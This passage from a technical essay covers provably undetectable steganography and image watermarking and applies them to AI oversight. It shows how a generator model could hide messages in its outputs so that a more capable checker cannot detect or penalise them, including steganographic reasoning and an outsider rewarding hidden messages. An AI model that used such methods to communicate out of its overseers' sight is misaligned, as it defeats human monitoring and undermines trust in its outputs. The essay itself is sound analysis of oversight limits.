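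The checker can run this test only if it knows which images are in which half. It knows this if $f$ is public, as in one of the two constructions by Hopper and colleagues, where only the mask is secret. If $f$ is secret but never changes, the checker can still discover the split by counting how often each image appears.

### Two draws with a secret function

The other construction uses a new secret function $f$ for every output, so it doesn't need an even split. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues, 2009) analyses a version that makes at most two draws. The generator draws an image and outputs it if $f$ gives the bit to be sent. Otherwise it draws a second image and outputs that one, whatever bit $f$ gives. The paper proves that if $f$ is a completely random function, the output has exactly the clean distribution, even when that distribution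 is very uneven and no mask is used.

A small case shows why. Let there be two images, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A random function is equally likely to give the wanted bit to both images, to neither, to A alone or to B alone:

| Images with the wanted bit | Probability that the generator outputs A |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.9 |
| A alone | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 |
| B alone | 0.9² = 0.81 |
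| Average | 0.9 |

A comes out too often when only A fits, and too rarely by the same amount when only B fits. A checker that does not know the function can measure only the average, which equals the clean probability.

If the generator allows itself a third draw, its outputs no longer match clean ones exactly. The probability of A becomes 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 when only A fits and 0.9³ = 0.729 when only B fits, and the average drops from 0.9 to 0.882, a detectable difference. The 2002 conference paper allowed as many draws as the key has bits and treated the result as exact. In the full version, Hopper and colleagues corrected what they call a small error in this construction, probably this one. Extra draws do little harm when no single image is likely, and Kiayias and colleagues note that in that case they are a good way to reduce errors.

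Errors are the price of stopping after two draws, because the second image may have the wrong value too. The receiver gets the right bit with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \Pr[\text{the two draws differ}]$$

For eight equally likely images this is 1/2 + 7/32, or about 72%, and it can never exceed 75%. The generator therefore has to spread its message over many outputs with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy for the receiver to repair the mistakes. From the rate that Kiayias and colleagues give, each hidden bit costs at least five outputs in the best case and about 22 if the likeliest output has a probability of one half. (An "output" can be a small part of something larger, such as one word of a text.)

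### The reduction to a pseudorandom function

A completely random function on images is impossible to store, because the generator and receiver would need to agree on a separate random bit for each of the $2^{25{,}165{,}824}$ possible colour images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Hopper and colleagues instead use a *pseudorandom function*, which computes the bit from the image, a counter and a short key. Nobody without the key can feasibly tell its values from random ones. The counter goes up with every output, so each output gets what looks like a new function.

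Replacing a random function with a pseudorandom one does not make the messages detectable. The proof is a *reduction*, which turns any successful detector of messages into a successful attack on the pseudorandom function.

Suppose a checker can tell encoded images from clean ones with an advantage of 0.1. An attacker trying to break the pseudorandom function has a box that computes either that function with an unknown key or a truly random function, and must determine which. The attacker draws clean images from the generator and follows the encoding procedure, using the box wherever the procedure calls for $f$. The attacker then gives the results to the checker and copies its answer.

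If the box contains a truly random function, the images have exactly the clean distribution, and the checker flags them as often as it flags clean images. If the box contains the pseudorandom function, the images are genuine encoded images, and the checker flags them 10 percentage points more often. The attacker can therefore tell the two kinds of box apart with an advantage of 0.1. The attack takes only as long as drawing and sorting the images and running the checker. Since no feasible attack on a pseudorandom function has more than a negligible advantage, no feasible checker does either.

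The theorem states that a checker running for time $t$ can have no greater advantage than the best attack on the function, where the attack may run slightly longer than $t$. The argument doesn't depend on what the images contain or how the checker works, so it applies equally to a statistical test, a neural network and a person inspecting the images.

Sampling is a practical weak point of the reduction. Hopper and colleagues assume that the sender can draw independent samples from a perfect source of clean outputs under identical conditions, and they warn that a real warden would exploit any departure from this. A person asked to write the same letter twice will not produce two independent letters, but a generative model comes much closer because it can answer the same request again with new random numbers and no memory of the first attempt.

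### Couplings of messages and outputs

Rejection sampling proves that undetectable messages are possible, but it wastes most of the generator's capacity to carry a message. Each of the eight images could have stood for three bits, and the method used them for only one. A 2023 theorem by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describes every perfectly undetectable method, including the efficient ones. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota, Sam and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem in terms of couplings.

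A *coupling* of two distributions is a joint distribution whose marginals are those two distributions. Here, it is a table with one row per masked message and one column per output, in which each row adds up to the probability of its masked message and each column adds up to the clean probability of its output. According to the theorem, an encoding method is perfectly undetectable if and only if it comes from such a table.

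Take a masked bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a generator that draws the cat facing left 60% of the time and facing right 40% of the time:

| | Cat faces left | Cat faces right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Masked bit 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The generator follows the row for its masked bit. If the bit is 0, it always draws the cat facing left. If the bit is 1, it draws the cat facing right with probability 0.4/0.5 = 80% and facing left otherwise. The bottom row shows that cats face left exactly 60% of the time overall, as in clean outputs. This removes the advantage of 0.1 that the checker had when the generator forced each bit into its own half.

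The table shows why the equivalence holds. Any method for turning masked messages into outputs produces such a table, whose row totals are automatically correct. The column totals are the probabilities of the encoded outputs. If they equal the clean probabilities, the table is a coupling and the message is perfectly undetectable. Otherwise, some test has an advantage in telling encoded outputs from clean ones.

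Matching the clean outputs exactly leaves the receiver with some uncertainty. A cat facing right always means 1, but a cat facing left means 0 only five times out of six. On average, one picture conveys 0.61 bits, so the generator has to repeat itself a little. Other couplings do worse. With 0.3 and 0.2 in both rows, the totals are still correct and the message is undetectable, but the picture no longer depends on the bit, so the receiver learns nothing.

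The best table has the lowest joint entropy, meaning roughly that it concentrates the probability in as few cells as possible. Finding it exactly is computationally hard (NP-hard), but Sokota and colleagues cite fast methods that come within about half a bit of the optimum. Real outputs have too many possibilities to fit in one table, so practical methods build the coupling step by step, for example one word at a time.

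Wang, Pei and colleagues compared methods for language models and found that several well-known ones alter the probabilities slightly in practice, either because the computer rounds numbers or because groups of words that should be equally likely are not. The coupling method by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues avoids this in theory, but *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that its receivers get some bits wrong and that it is slow for large vocabularies. Wang, Pei and colleagues' own method replaces only the step in which a model picks its next random choice. They prove that it leaves the probabilities unchanged, and report hiding 755 bits per second in text from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 5,046 bits per second in images from a diffusion model. At these speeds, computing time is no longer a serious obstacle to hiding messages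 in this way.

### An undetectable watermark for images

A watermark for AI-generated pictures is similar to Taylor's cat example. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) wanted to let companies mark their pictures without reducing their quality and without anyone else noticing the mark. The company holds the key and is both sender and receiver, while everyone else is in the position of a checker.

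The method hides a message in the grid of random numbers from which a diffusion model starts. The model removes noise from this grid in many small steps and turns the result into a picture. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model Gunn and colleagues used, the grid has 16,384 numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The watermark keeps the sizes of the numbers but sets their signs according to a *pseudorandom code*, a keyed way of writing a message as a string of bits that looks random without the key. The model then generates the picture as usual. To read the message, the company runs the process backwards to estimate the original grid and looks at the signs. The estimate contains mistakes, but the code includes enough redundancy to correct them.

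Gunn and colleagues prove that their watermark is computationally undetectable. No feasible algorithm can tell watermarked pictures from ordinary ones with more than a negligible advantage, even if it requests many pictures and chooses each request based on earlier results. The proof is another reduction. Drawing a picture from a grid of signs is a feasible computation, so anyone who could recognise watermarked pictures could also recognise the code's strings by first drawing pictures from them. The watermark therefore cannot worsen any quality score that a computer can feasibly calculate, because the score could then be used to detect the watermark.

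They compared their method with eight others, including Gaussian Shading, whose inventors had also proved that it leaves pictures unchanged, though their proof covers only a single picture. Gaussian Shading picks a region of the space of starting grids as its key and draws every picture from that region, so one picture looks normal but many pictures are too similar to one another. In a series of pictures of a rose breaking through ice, the flower was always in the same place. The 60% bit had a milder form of the same flaw, because its bias was hard to detect in one output but easy to detect in a thousand.

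The detection experiments trained an image classifier, ResNet18, on 7,500 watermarked pictures and 7,500 ordinary ones. For the other methods in this test, it learned to recognise the watermark perfectly in unseen pictures. For the new method, it eventually memorised the training pictures but was right only 50% of the time on unseen ones, the same as guessing.

The watermark could carry 512 bits that survived many attempts to remove it, or up to 2,500 bits (about 312 characters of text) if nobody tampered with the picture. After JPEG compression strong enough to visibly blur the pictures, the company could still recognise 94% of the watermarks, down from 100%. A message can therefore be both hard to remove and hard to detect, though settings that improve one make the other worse.

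Gunn and colleagues warn that the version they tested is not secure against a determined opponent. The theorem applies as the grid and the code's parameters grow together, but the experiments used small fixed values that do not meet the conditions of the proof. The code's strings satisfy secret rules, each linking a few signs, and a checker can search for these rules by brute force. With three signs per rule, as in most of the experiments, the search takes on the order of $16{,}384^2$ steps, or about 270 million, which is easy for a computer. Seven signs per rule would raise this to about $2^{84}$ steps. At that setting, the key holder could still recognise the watermark in unaltered pictures, but it would survive less tampering. Gunn and colleagues also note that known attacks on the code run in quasi-polynomial time, which is much faster than brute force on a good cipher. They advise against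 using the scheme in its current form for steganography.

The classifier's failure is weaker evidence of undetectability than it appears. The neural network found nothing in 15,000 pictures, but a simple search aimed at the code's structure would have succeeded. The theorem is stronger evidence, but it holds only if the mathematical problem behind the code is as hard as cryptographers believe and the parameters are large enough.

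### Freedom of choice as the limit

All these methods replace random choices that the generator would have made anyway, so the receiver cannot extract more bits than those choices contain. Berndt and Liśkiewicz give the example of an encryption program that uses 10 bits of randomness for each message it encrypts. If somebody secretly replaces the program with one that leaks information through its choices, each encrypted message can reliably carry at most 10 hidden bits. If the original program makes no random choices, a checker can find any change in its output by running the original on the same input, and Berndt and Liśkiewicz prove that no undetectable replacement exists. Some digital signature schemes allow exactly one valid signature per message, which closes the channel that Simmons found.

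For outputs that are not equally likely, the limit is the entropy of the clean distribution:

$$H = \sum_x P_{\text{clean}}(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{P_{\text{clean}}(x)}$$

The entropy is 3 bits for the eight images and 0.97 bits for the cat that faces left 60% of the time. The number of acceptable outputs can overstate how much a generator can hide undetectably. Suppose a clean generator returns one picture 99.9% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others. The entropy is then about 0.02 bits, so a generator needs nearly 50 pictures to hide a single bit undetectably. If the checker only tested whether each picture was acceptable, the generator could signal almost 10 bits with one picture by choosing freely among all 1,000.

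Hopper and colleagues build the same limit into their definitions by requiring that, every so often, the sender has a real alternative to the most likely output. Without this condition, the sender can become unable to finish the message. A generator that must answer "7 × 8" with only the digits 56 has no alternative, so its answer carries no hidden bit. The answer's timing may still carry one if the generator can choose when to send it and the receiver can observe when it arrives.

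## Why a more capable checker still cannot tell

Suppose that a generator hides messages by one of these methods, and that the checker is better than the generator at everything, including statistics and cryptography. The argument that the checker will still fail has four premises:

1. Encoded outputs match clean ones in distribution, either exactly or so closely that no feasible test separates them.
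2. The checker sees only the outputs.
3. The checker cannot guess the key.
4. The checker's extra ability does not break the cryptography that the method relies on.

A checker applies some procedure to the generator's output to produce a score. If outputs look the same with and without a hidden message, the scores will too. A more capable checker applies a better procedure to the same outputs, so it still cannot tell them apart. This argument depends on four premises, each of which fails in some real cases.

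The generator must be good enough at cryptography to achieve the match in distribution. To use a short key, it must evaluate something like a pseudorandom function while it works, which takes a long chain of dependent steps. According to *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a list of research problems from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), cryptographically strong methods usually need much deeper circuits than a language model evaluates internally. It is therefore unclear whether a network could learn them, or whether training would lead it to. A generator that can run ordinary software does not have this limit. The argument therefore covers a generator that is weaker than its checker, as long as it can do the necessary cryptography.

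Taylor's example is constructed so that the second premise holds. On Arbital, Taylor considers letting the checker see the generator's thought processes as well, so that it has all the information the generator had. The premise would then be false, and the argument would no longer hold. But Taylor objects that the checker would have to understand something about how the generator's mind works, and would prefer a solution that assumed less.

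A checker cannot feasibly guess a long, random key. Even at $10^{18}$ keys per second, trying all 128-bit keys would take about $1.1 \times 10^{13}$ years, almost 800 times the age of the universe. But some systems use short keys. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that T2SMark, a recent watermark for AI-generated images, uses keys of only 16 bits, so an attacker can try all 65,536 possible values. A long key can also be guessed if it comes from a predictable source. If the sender computes a 128-bit key from one of a million common phrases, the checker needs at most a million guesses.

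### Three meanings of "more capable"

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the checker is better at.

| The checker has | Computational undetectability | Perfect undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge and judgement | Survives, unless the cryptography has a flaw that the checker finds | Survives |
| More computing power | Survives if the key is long enough | Survives |
| Unlimited computing power | Fails | Survives |

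A checker with better knowledge and judgement may know more about cats, drawing, statistics and the generator's habits, but this doesn't help it detect the message if there is no feasible attack on the pseudorandom function. The reduction to that function covers every procedure that runs in feasible time, including the checker's reasoning. Greater intelligence would help only if a feasible attack existed that nobody had noticed, because the checker might find it.

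Extra computing power is easy to offset. A checker that becomes a million times faster can search keys about 20 bits longer in the same time, since $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. The generator can therefore cancel the gain by adding 20 bits to its key, which hardly slows it down. A large quantum computer would do more damage. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about the square root of the usual number of steps, so a 128-bit key would take around $2^{64}$ of them. A 256-bit key restores the original margin. (Public keys are another matter. Quantum computers could break the most widely used kinds outright.)

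Only perfect undetectability holds against a checker with unlimited computing power, and it requires a very long key. Computational undetectability is enough for the counterexample in the alignment argument, because Taylor's checker is smarter than the generator but does not have unlimited computing power.

### What a generator knows about its own output

Taylor gives two more examples with the same structure that are easier to analyse. Let $O$ be a one-way function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of practically any length into 256 bits. In the first example, the checker's goal is for the generator to output a string $y$ that equals $O(111x)$ for some $x$, which is the hash of a string beginning with 111. In the second, the goal is a string that is not the hash of any such string with a short $x$, so the generator ought to pick 256 bits at random.

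In both examples the checker receives $y$ and has no good way to score it. To produce a hash, the generator picks $x$ and computes $O$ once. The checker would have to work backwards from $y$, which is infeasible even for a checker far more intelligent than the generator.

The length of $x$ matters in these examples. If $x$ can have any length, infinitely many strings begin with 111 and there are only $2^{256}$ possible hashes, so almost certainly every $y$ is the hash of one of them and the question is trivial. If $x$ has 40 bits, the checker can hash all trillion or so candidates. If $x$ has 128 bits, there are too many candidates for the checker to hash. At most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible strings are hashes of a candidate, so a random string has at most a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of being one.

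The examples also need hashes of random inputs to look random, as people believe SHA-256's do. Being one-way doesn't guarantee this, because a function could be infeasible to reverse and still begin every output with ten zeros, which would let the checker recognise hashes easily. Requiring random-looking outputs adds no new assumption in principle, because cryptographers know how to build functions that have them from any one-way function.

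This example illustrates Christiano's point about informed oversight. The generator chooses $x$ first and computes one hash to get $y$, so it can tell that $y$ came from that $x$. A stronger checker never gets this information. A checker can be more capable overall and still lack information that a weaker generator had when it made an object, such as where the object came from or what it is for. That information need not be recoverable from the object. In the cat picture example, the missing information is that the generator chose this picture over another because it stood for a 1.

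### Why innocence has no short proof

If the task is to produce a hash, the generator can prove it did so by handing over $x$, which the checker can confirm with a single computation. If the task is to produce a string that is not a hash, $x$ can only prove that the generator failed to comply. To prove that it complied, the generator would have to rule out all $2^{128}$ possible values of $x$, and nothing it could show would do that. The reply under Taylor's entry puts the cat pictures in the same category.

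An accuser with the key can convict a picture in a fraction of a second by reading out the message. An innocent generator can hand over a key that produces gibberish, but this shows only that nobody used that key. It cannot hand over every other key, and the guilty generator can make the same gesture. (Complexity theorists know this pattern well: a "yes" has a short certificate, and a "no" may have none.)

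A key convicts only because it is short. Suppose that a 128-bit key extracts 125 characters of readable English from a picture, stored as 1,000 bits. If as many as $2^{200}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible strings are readable English, the expected number of keys that would do this to a clean picture by luck is

$$2^{128} \times \frac{2^{200}}{2^{1000}} = 2^{-672}$$

so coincidence is out of the question. A one-bit message is different, because about half of all keys extract a 1 from any picture. To prove that the generator is sending single bits, an accuser needs many pictures and one short key that makes sense of all of them.

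Taylor mentions that one could avoid the problem for hashes by making the generator produce its string in a provably random way. This works because any random string will do. Taylor doubts that it generalises to significantly different problems.

### The code behind the image watermark

The image watermark by Gunn and colleagues shows how the fourth premise can fail in practice. A random string of bits satisfies about half of the secret rules that link positions in the watermark's pseudorandom code, while a string from the code satisfies noticeably more than half, even after some noise. A checker that learned even some of the rules could therefore detect the watermark, given enough pictures. Gunn and colleagues had warned that their parameters were too small. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out how much computation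 the attacks require.

One of their attacks starts from the code's public key, which lets anyone write strings in the code but is not supposed to reveal the rules. For a code with $n$ positions and $t$ positions per rule, the main term in the cost is

$$\binom{n/2}{\lceil t/2 \rceil}$$

This is the number of ways to choose half a rule's positions from half of the code. With 16,384 positions and four per rule, it is about 34 million, compared with $3 \times 10^{15}$ ways to choose a whole rule. Other factors add to the work, but the image scheme's security against this attack stayed below 46 bits for every parameter choice that Wang and colleagues examined. A computer that does a billion operations per second can do $2^{46}$ operations in less than 20 hours. The fastest detection they report takes $2^{22}$ operations, or about four million.

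Another attack exploits the way existing implementations generate keys. In the version for text, 1% of the public key's rows are random, and each of the others is the sum of $t-1$ of these. A code with 16,384 positions and three positions per rule has 164 random rows, which form 13,366 pairs. The other rows, about 16,220 of them, are each the sum of one of these pairs, so some must be identical. Apart from noise, positions with identical rows always carry the same bit or always opposite bits, and a checker can look for these patterns. Wang and colleagues found that with three or four positions per rule, nearly every key for the text scheme is weak.

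They tried both attacks on Stable Diffusion and on a DeepSeek language model, and under some parameter settings the attacks succeeded every time. (The text watermark had a more basic problem. At reasonable text quality the model's word choices contained too little randomness, and even the rightful key holder could not find the watermark.)

Four million operations is much less work than training the image classifier that had failed on these pictures. A checker with better knowledge can therefore defeat a hiding method that looks secure if the method's parameters or key generation are faulty. The first attack needs the public key, so it would not work if the sender and receiver kept that key secret.

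The repairs only partly work. Larger parameters make the rules harder to recover, and a revised procedure makes weak keys much rarer. But Wang and colleagues found an attack that removes the watermark. To resist it at the usual 128-bit security level, the code would need more than $2^{24}$ positions, and they put the longest output of current language models at $2^{15}$ tokens (words or pieces of words). They think image watermarks may still be practical, with weaker guarantees of undetectability.

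In October 2026 most of the same group proposed a replacement whose confidentiality depends only on a pseudorandom function with a 256-bit key. Nobody can read the message without the key, but this is a weaker guarantee than undetectability. The receiver has to recover a random number from the picture before it can compute the function's mask, and a checker might recognise the redundancy that protects this number. The scheme suits a company that wants to label its pictures and does not mind if people know about the label, but it would not suit Simmons's prisoners, who have to hide the fact that they are sending secret messages.

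### Attacks found by AI

A capable checker might also discover new attacks on the cryptography, as AI systems did several times in 2026. In July Anthropic announced two attacks by its model Claude Mythos. The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, calls one a meaningful break of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, because it lowers the estimated security of one version from 128 bits to at most 108. The other improves on earlier attacks on AES-128, a standard shared-key cipher, but only when the cipher runs for seven of its ten rounds. Aumasson suggests that the model's failure to find a stronger attack on AES, or any attack on the full cipher, may be more significant than what it did find.

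In November Anthropic presented a quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind several new public-key standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations even on the smallest versions of the standards, which is more than earlier attacks needed, and those were already impractical. The attack matters because the number of operations it needs grows much more slowly than anyone expected as the structured parts of the lattice get larger, and CIRG expects improvements soon. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

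Both HAWK and the lattice standards are public-key systems, which need mathematical structure so that one key can undo what the other does. Ben-Sasson (2026) argues in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that AI is exceptionally good at spotting such structure and that hash functions, which have less of it, will resist AI better. (Ben-Sasson has spent years on hash-based methods and runs a company that uses them.) If this is right, a generator that writes to an outsider's public key is more exposed to a capable checker than one that shares a secret key with its receiver. Hiding with a shared key needs only a pseudorandom function, and there are many candidates, so a generator whose function is broken can switch to another. Switching does not protect outputs it has already released, which a checker may have stored.

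Cryptographers disagree about how far AI cryptanalysis will go. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) reports that Matthew Green is pessimistic about both shared-key and public-key ciphers. Schneier is more optimistic because cryptographers tend to over-engineer their designs. The published attacks may also be an incomplete guide. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) report that three US government bodies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though these posed no immediate and widespread threat. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) attributes the alarm to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders cannot yet judge whether those findings affect pseudorandom functions.

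### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain search problems are. Looking for a key is a search problem, so the result might seem to undermine the argument that a more capable checker still cannot detect hidden messages without the key.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT. An instance of this problem is a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables, each of the form "this or that or the other", and the task is to determine whether some assignment satisfies them all. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as, apart from a minor factor,

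$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, so no fixed $c$ works. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis, and its algorithm counts the solutions too.

A checker can turn its search into a 3-SAT problem by asking whether any key decodes these outputs into a sensible message. But the number of variables is then roughly the number of logic gates needed to test a key, which is much larger than the number of bits in the key. Testing one key of a cipher like AES takes tens of thousands of gates. For $n = 30{,}000$ (with logarithms to base 2),

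$$\frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}} \approx \frac{3.89}{3.86} \approx 1$$

so, ignoring the unknown constant, the exponent is still about 30,000. Trying the 128-bit keys one by one has an exponent of 128.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that its faster version beats exhaustive search only at $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a problem. The figure applies only to OpenAI's algorithm, and a follow-up from the same month, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, already reduces the sizes at which Anthropic's version beats exhaustive search. Still, neither refutation is a reason to lengthen a key today.

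For very long keys, the new algorithm eventually beats exhaustive search if testing a $k$-bit key takes a number of gates proportional to $k$, so such functions can no longer be exponentially hard to reverse. If the number of gates grows like $k^2$, the algorithm has no advantage over exhaustive search. Fortnow similarly notes that translating other famous problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the algorithm to help. OpenAI's result has had some effect on public-key systems, since CIRG mentions new attacks on structured lattices that use the result and take slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers.

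None of this contradicts the existence of one-way functions. Computational undetectability requires only that an attack's running time grow faster than every fixed power of the key length, and the new running time still does. The refutation removed some theoretical support for one-way functions. For example, *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* gave conditions under which a form of one-way function exists if the hypothesis is true. But Fortnow points out that beating exponential time on every problem whose solutions are easy to check would require a far faster algorithm for 3-SAT, with a running time of $2^{n^{o(1)}}$ (the exponent on $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows). OpenAI's algorithm is not nearly that fast.

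The fourth premise remains unproved. One-way functions can exist only if P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, and even a proof would not be enough. It would show that some instances are hard, but cryptography needs instances that are hard on average and easy to generate together with their solutions. If P equalled NP and somebody found a fast enough algorithm, a checker could find short keys. It could also prove that an innocent generator's picture contains no message under any short key.

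### One-time pads

A one-time pad makes the fourth premise unnecessary. Suppose the generator's masked message is 10110010. If the message was 00000000, the pad was 10110010, and if the message was 11111111, the pad was 01001101. Each of the 256 possible messages corresponds to exactly one pad, and all pads are equally likely, so the masked bits have the same distribution whatever the message is. If the generator then encodes them with an exact coupling, its pictures have exactly the same distribution as clean ones. A checker with unlimited computing power can try every pad, but it will get every message once, with no reason to prefer any of them. The proof relies only on counting, so no algorithm, quantum computer or proof that P equals NP can undermine it.

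This requires a very long key. At 512 hidden bits per picture, a million pictures use 64 megabytes of pad, which the generator and receiver must both have beforehand. They cannot reuse any of it. If two messages share a pad, adding the masked versions bit by bit cancels the pad and leaves the sum of the two messages, which is not random.

With a one-time pad, even an extracted message does not prove the generator's guilt. For any picture and any message of the right length, someone can construct a pad that extracts the message from the picture. A checker that receives a pad and an incriminating text from an accuser therefore cannot tell whether the generator hid the text or the accuser made it up.

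## What the checker's blindness does to the reward

In reward-based training, the generator answers a request $x$ with an output $y$, and the checker gives it a reward $B(x, y)$. The designer wants the output's true worth $U(x, y)$ to be high, but training only pushes the generator to increase $B$.

There is a good argument that a better-informed checker is enough to make these goals coincide. Suppose the checker pays its honest estimate of the output's worth, and the generator picks the output for which it expects the highest payment. Write $\mathbb{E}_G$ for an average over what the generator considers possible, and $\mathbb{E}_C$ for the same from the checker's position. If the checker knows everything that the generator knows, the law of iterated expectations gives

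$$\mathbb{E}_G[B(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_G\big[\mathbb{E}_C[U(x,y)]\big] = \mathbb{E}_G[U(x,y)]$$

For example, the generator may give a picture a 70% chance of being acceptable (worth 1) and a 30% chance of being unacceptable (worth 0). The checker can tell which it is and gives a reward of 1 or 0 accordingly. The generator's expected reward is therefore 0.7, the same as its own estimate of the picture's worth, so it maximizes its expected reward by doing what it estimates is best.

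This argument works for ideal reasoners, who see at once everything that follows from what they know. Thinking teaches them nothing, so a checker that starts out better informed stays better informed. Real systems do learn by thinking, and a generator thinks about its own output while making it. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a version of the cat example in which the generator and the checker both know an outsider's public key and neither knows the private key. The generator encrypts a message with the public key and puts it in the picture's low-order bits. An ideal reasoner could work out the private key and read the message, but a real checker can't. The generator now knows something about $U$ that the checker doesn't, and the equation fails. (The example assumes that the low-order bits of an honest picture are uniformly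 random, which rejection sampling and couplings do not need.)

### Equal pay for clean and encoded outputs

The average score a rule gives depends only on the rule and on how often each output appears. If encoded and clean outputs have the same distribution, every scoring rule gives them the same average score. This includes any part of the score that measures the quality of the drawing, so the generator doesn't have to lower the quality to send its message.

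Now suppose that the distributions differ slightly, and that no feasible test has a distinguishing advantage greater than $e$. The checker runs a test and subtracts a penalty $P$ whenever the test flags an output. On average, encoding then costs the generator

$$P \times \big(\Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{encoded}] - \Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{clean}]\big) \le eP$$

A graded score does no better than a pass-or-fail one. Awarding between 0 and 1,000 points is the same as running 1,000 pass-or-fail tests ("is this worth at least 1 point?", "at least 2?" and so on) and giving a point for each pass. Each test has an advantage of at most $e$, so the average scores with and without a hidden message differ by at most $1{,}000e$.

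With $e = 10^{-6}$ and $P = 1{,}000$, the bound is 0.001. Any gain above 0.001 from encoding outweighs the expected penalty.

The checker could penalise every picture, but this lowers the reward for clean and encoded pictures equally, so the difference between them stays at zero. If the generator is allowed to decline requests, a large enough penalty trains it to stop drawing cats. The Arbital entry describes the same dilemma, in which the checker either rewards encoded pictures or fails to reward clean ones. Penalising only the obvious messages can make things worse by giving the generator a reason to switch to hidden ones. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) investigates this possibility.

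The equal-reward result compares encoded outputs with clean outputs that are just as varied. A generator that always returned the checker's highest-scoring picture might get more reward than either, but it couldn't hide a message because its output would never change. Reward therefore discourages hidden messages to the extent that it discourages variety. Developers of image generators usually want variety, and a checker that scores many pictures equally gives no extra reward for reducing it.

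### An outsider who pays for messages

Equal pay leaves the generator indifferent between encoding and not encoding. In an example of Christiano's, an outsider tips the balance by offering to reward the generator for hidden messages. If the offer is worth 0.01 to the generator and the expected penalty is 0.001, encoding pays. The example needs several premises:

- The offer reaches the generator, which expects the outsider to keep the promise.
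- The outsider has the key to the messages.
- The outsider's reward matters to the generator.
- It is worth more than $eP$ plus any effort that encoding takes.

It is hardest to see why an outsider's promise of a reward would affect the generator, since training responds only to the scores that the developers record. The outsider could influence those scores, however. If they include customer ratings, for instance, the outsider could pose as a customer and give top ratings to pictures that contain messages. Alternatively, the generator might already have a goal that the outsider can help it achieve. Its training would then have gone wrong in some other way, and the checker's scores could not correct the resulting behaviour, because they are the same with or without a message.

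A checker that can't detect hidden messages can't penalize a generator for sending them. But if the generator's only objective is its recorded score, and no outsider can influence that score, it still gains nothing by sending them.

### Plagiarism and heavier penalties

Christiano's plagiarism example is more realistic. The generator has to write an original critical analysis using a large library, and the checker has time to look at only a few of the books. The generator can therefore copy easily, while the checker would struggle to find the source. Taylor and colleagues use novels instead, and note that the generator could reword the text enough to evade a text search, though a person comparing the two books side by side would notice the copying immediately.

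A rival author, or a second AI system rewarded for finding sources, could name the source, and the checker could then settle the matter by reading it. Anyone can find the evidence in the library, and a checker that reads faster has a better chance of finding it. With a hidden message, only someone who holds a key or saw the encoding happen can give the checker such a hint.

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes that the checker examine a random selection of books and make up for the low chance of detection with a heavy penalty. If the checker compares an essay with 100 books out of a million, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a single copied source. If the generator gains 1 from copying, a penalty above 10,000 makes it lose on average.

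Saunders's method requires only that the chance of detection be greater than zero. Computationally undetectable messages often meet this condition too, because the checker can guess a key at random and see whether a readable message comes out. Here is what it would take to cancel a gain of 1:

| Check | Bad outputs flagged | Clean outputs flagged | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare an essay with 100 of 1,000,000 books | 1 in 10,000 | None | 10,000 |
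| Statistical test with an advantage of $10^{-6}$ | 30.0001% | 30% | 1,000,000 |
| One guess at a 128-bit key | 1 in $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | Practically none | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| Any test of a perfectly undetectable message | Same as clean | Same as encoded | No penalty is enough |

These penalties work on a generator that understands the rule and calculates its expected reward, which Saunders lists as an assumption. A generator that learns from experience has to be caught sometimes for the penalties to work. The checker would catch about 100 of a million plagiarised essays, which gives the generator something to learn from. But the checker would never guess a 128-bit key, so the generator would never experience the penalty.

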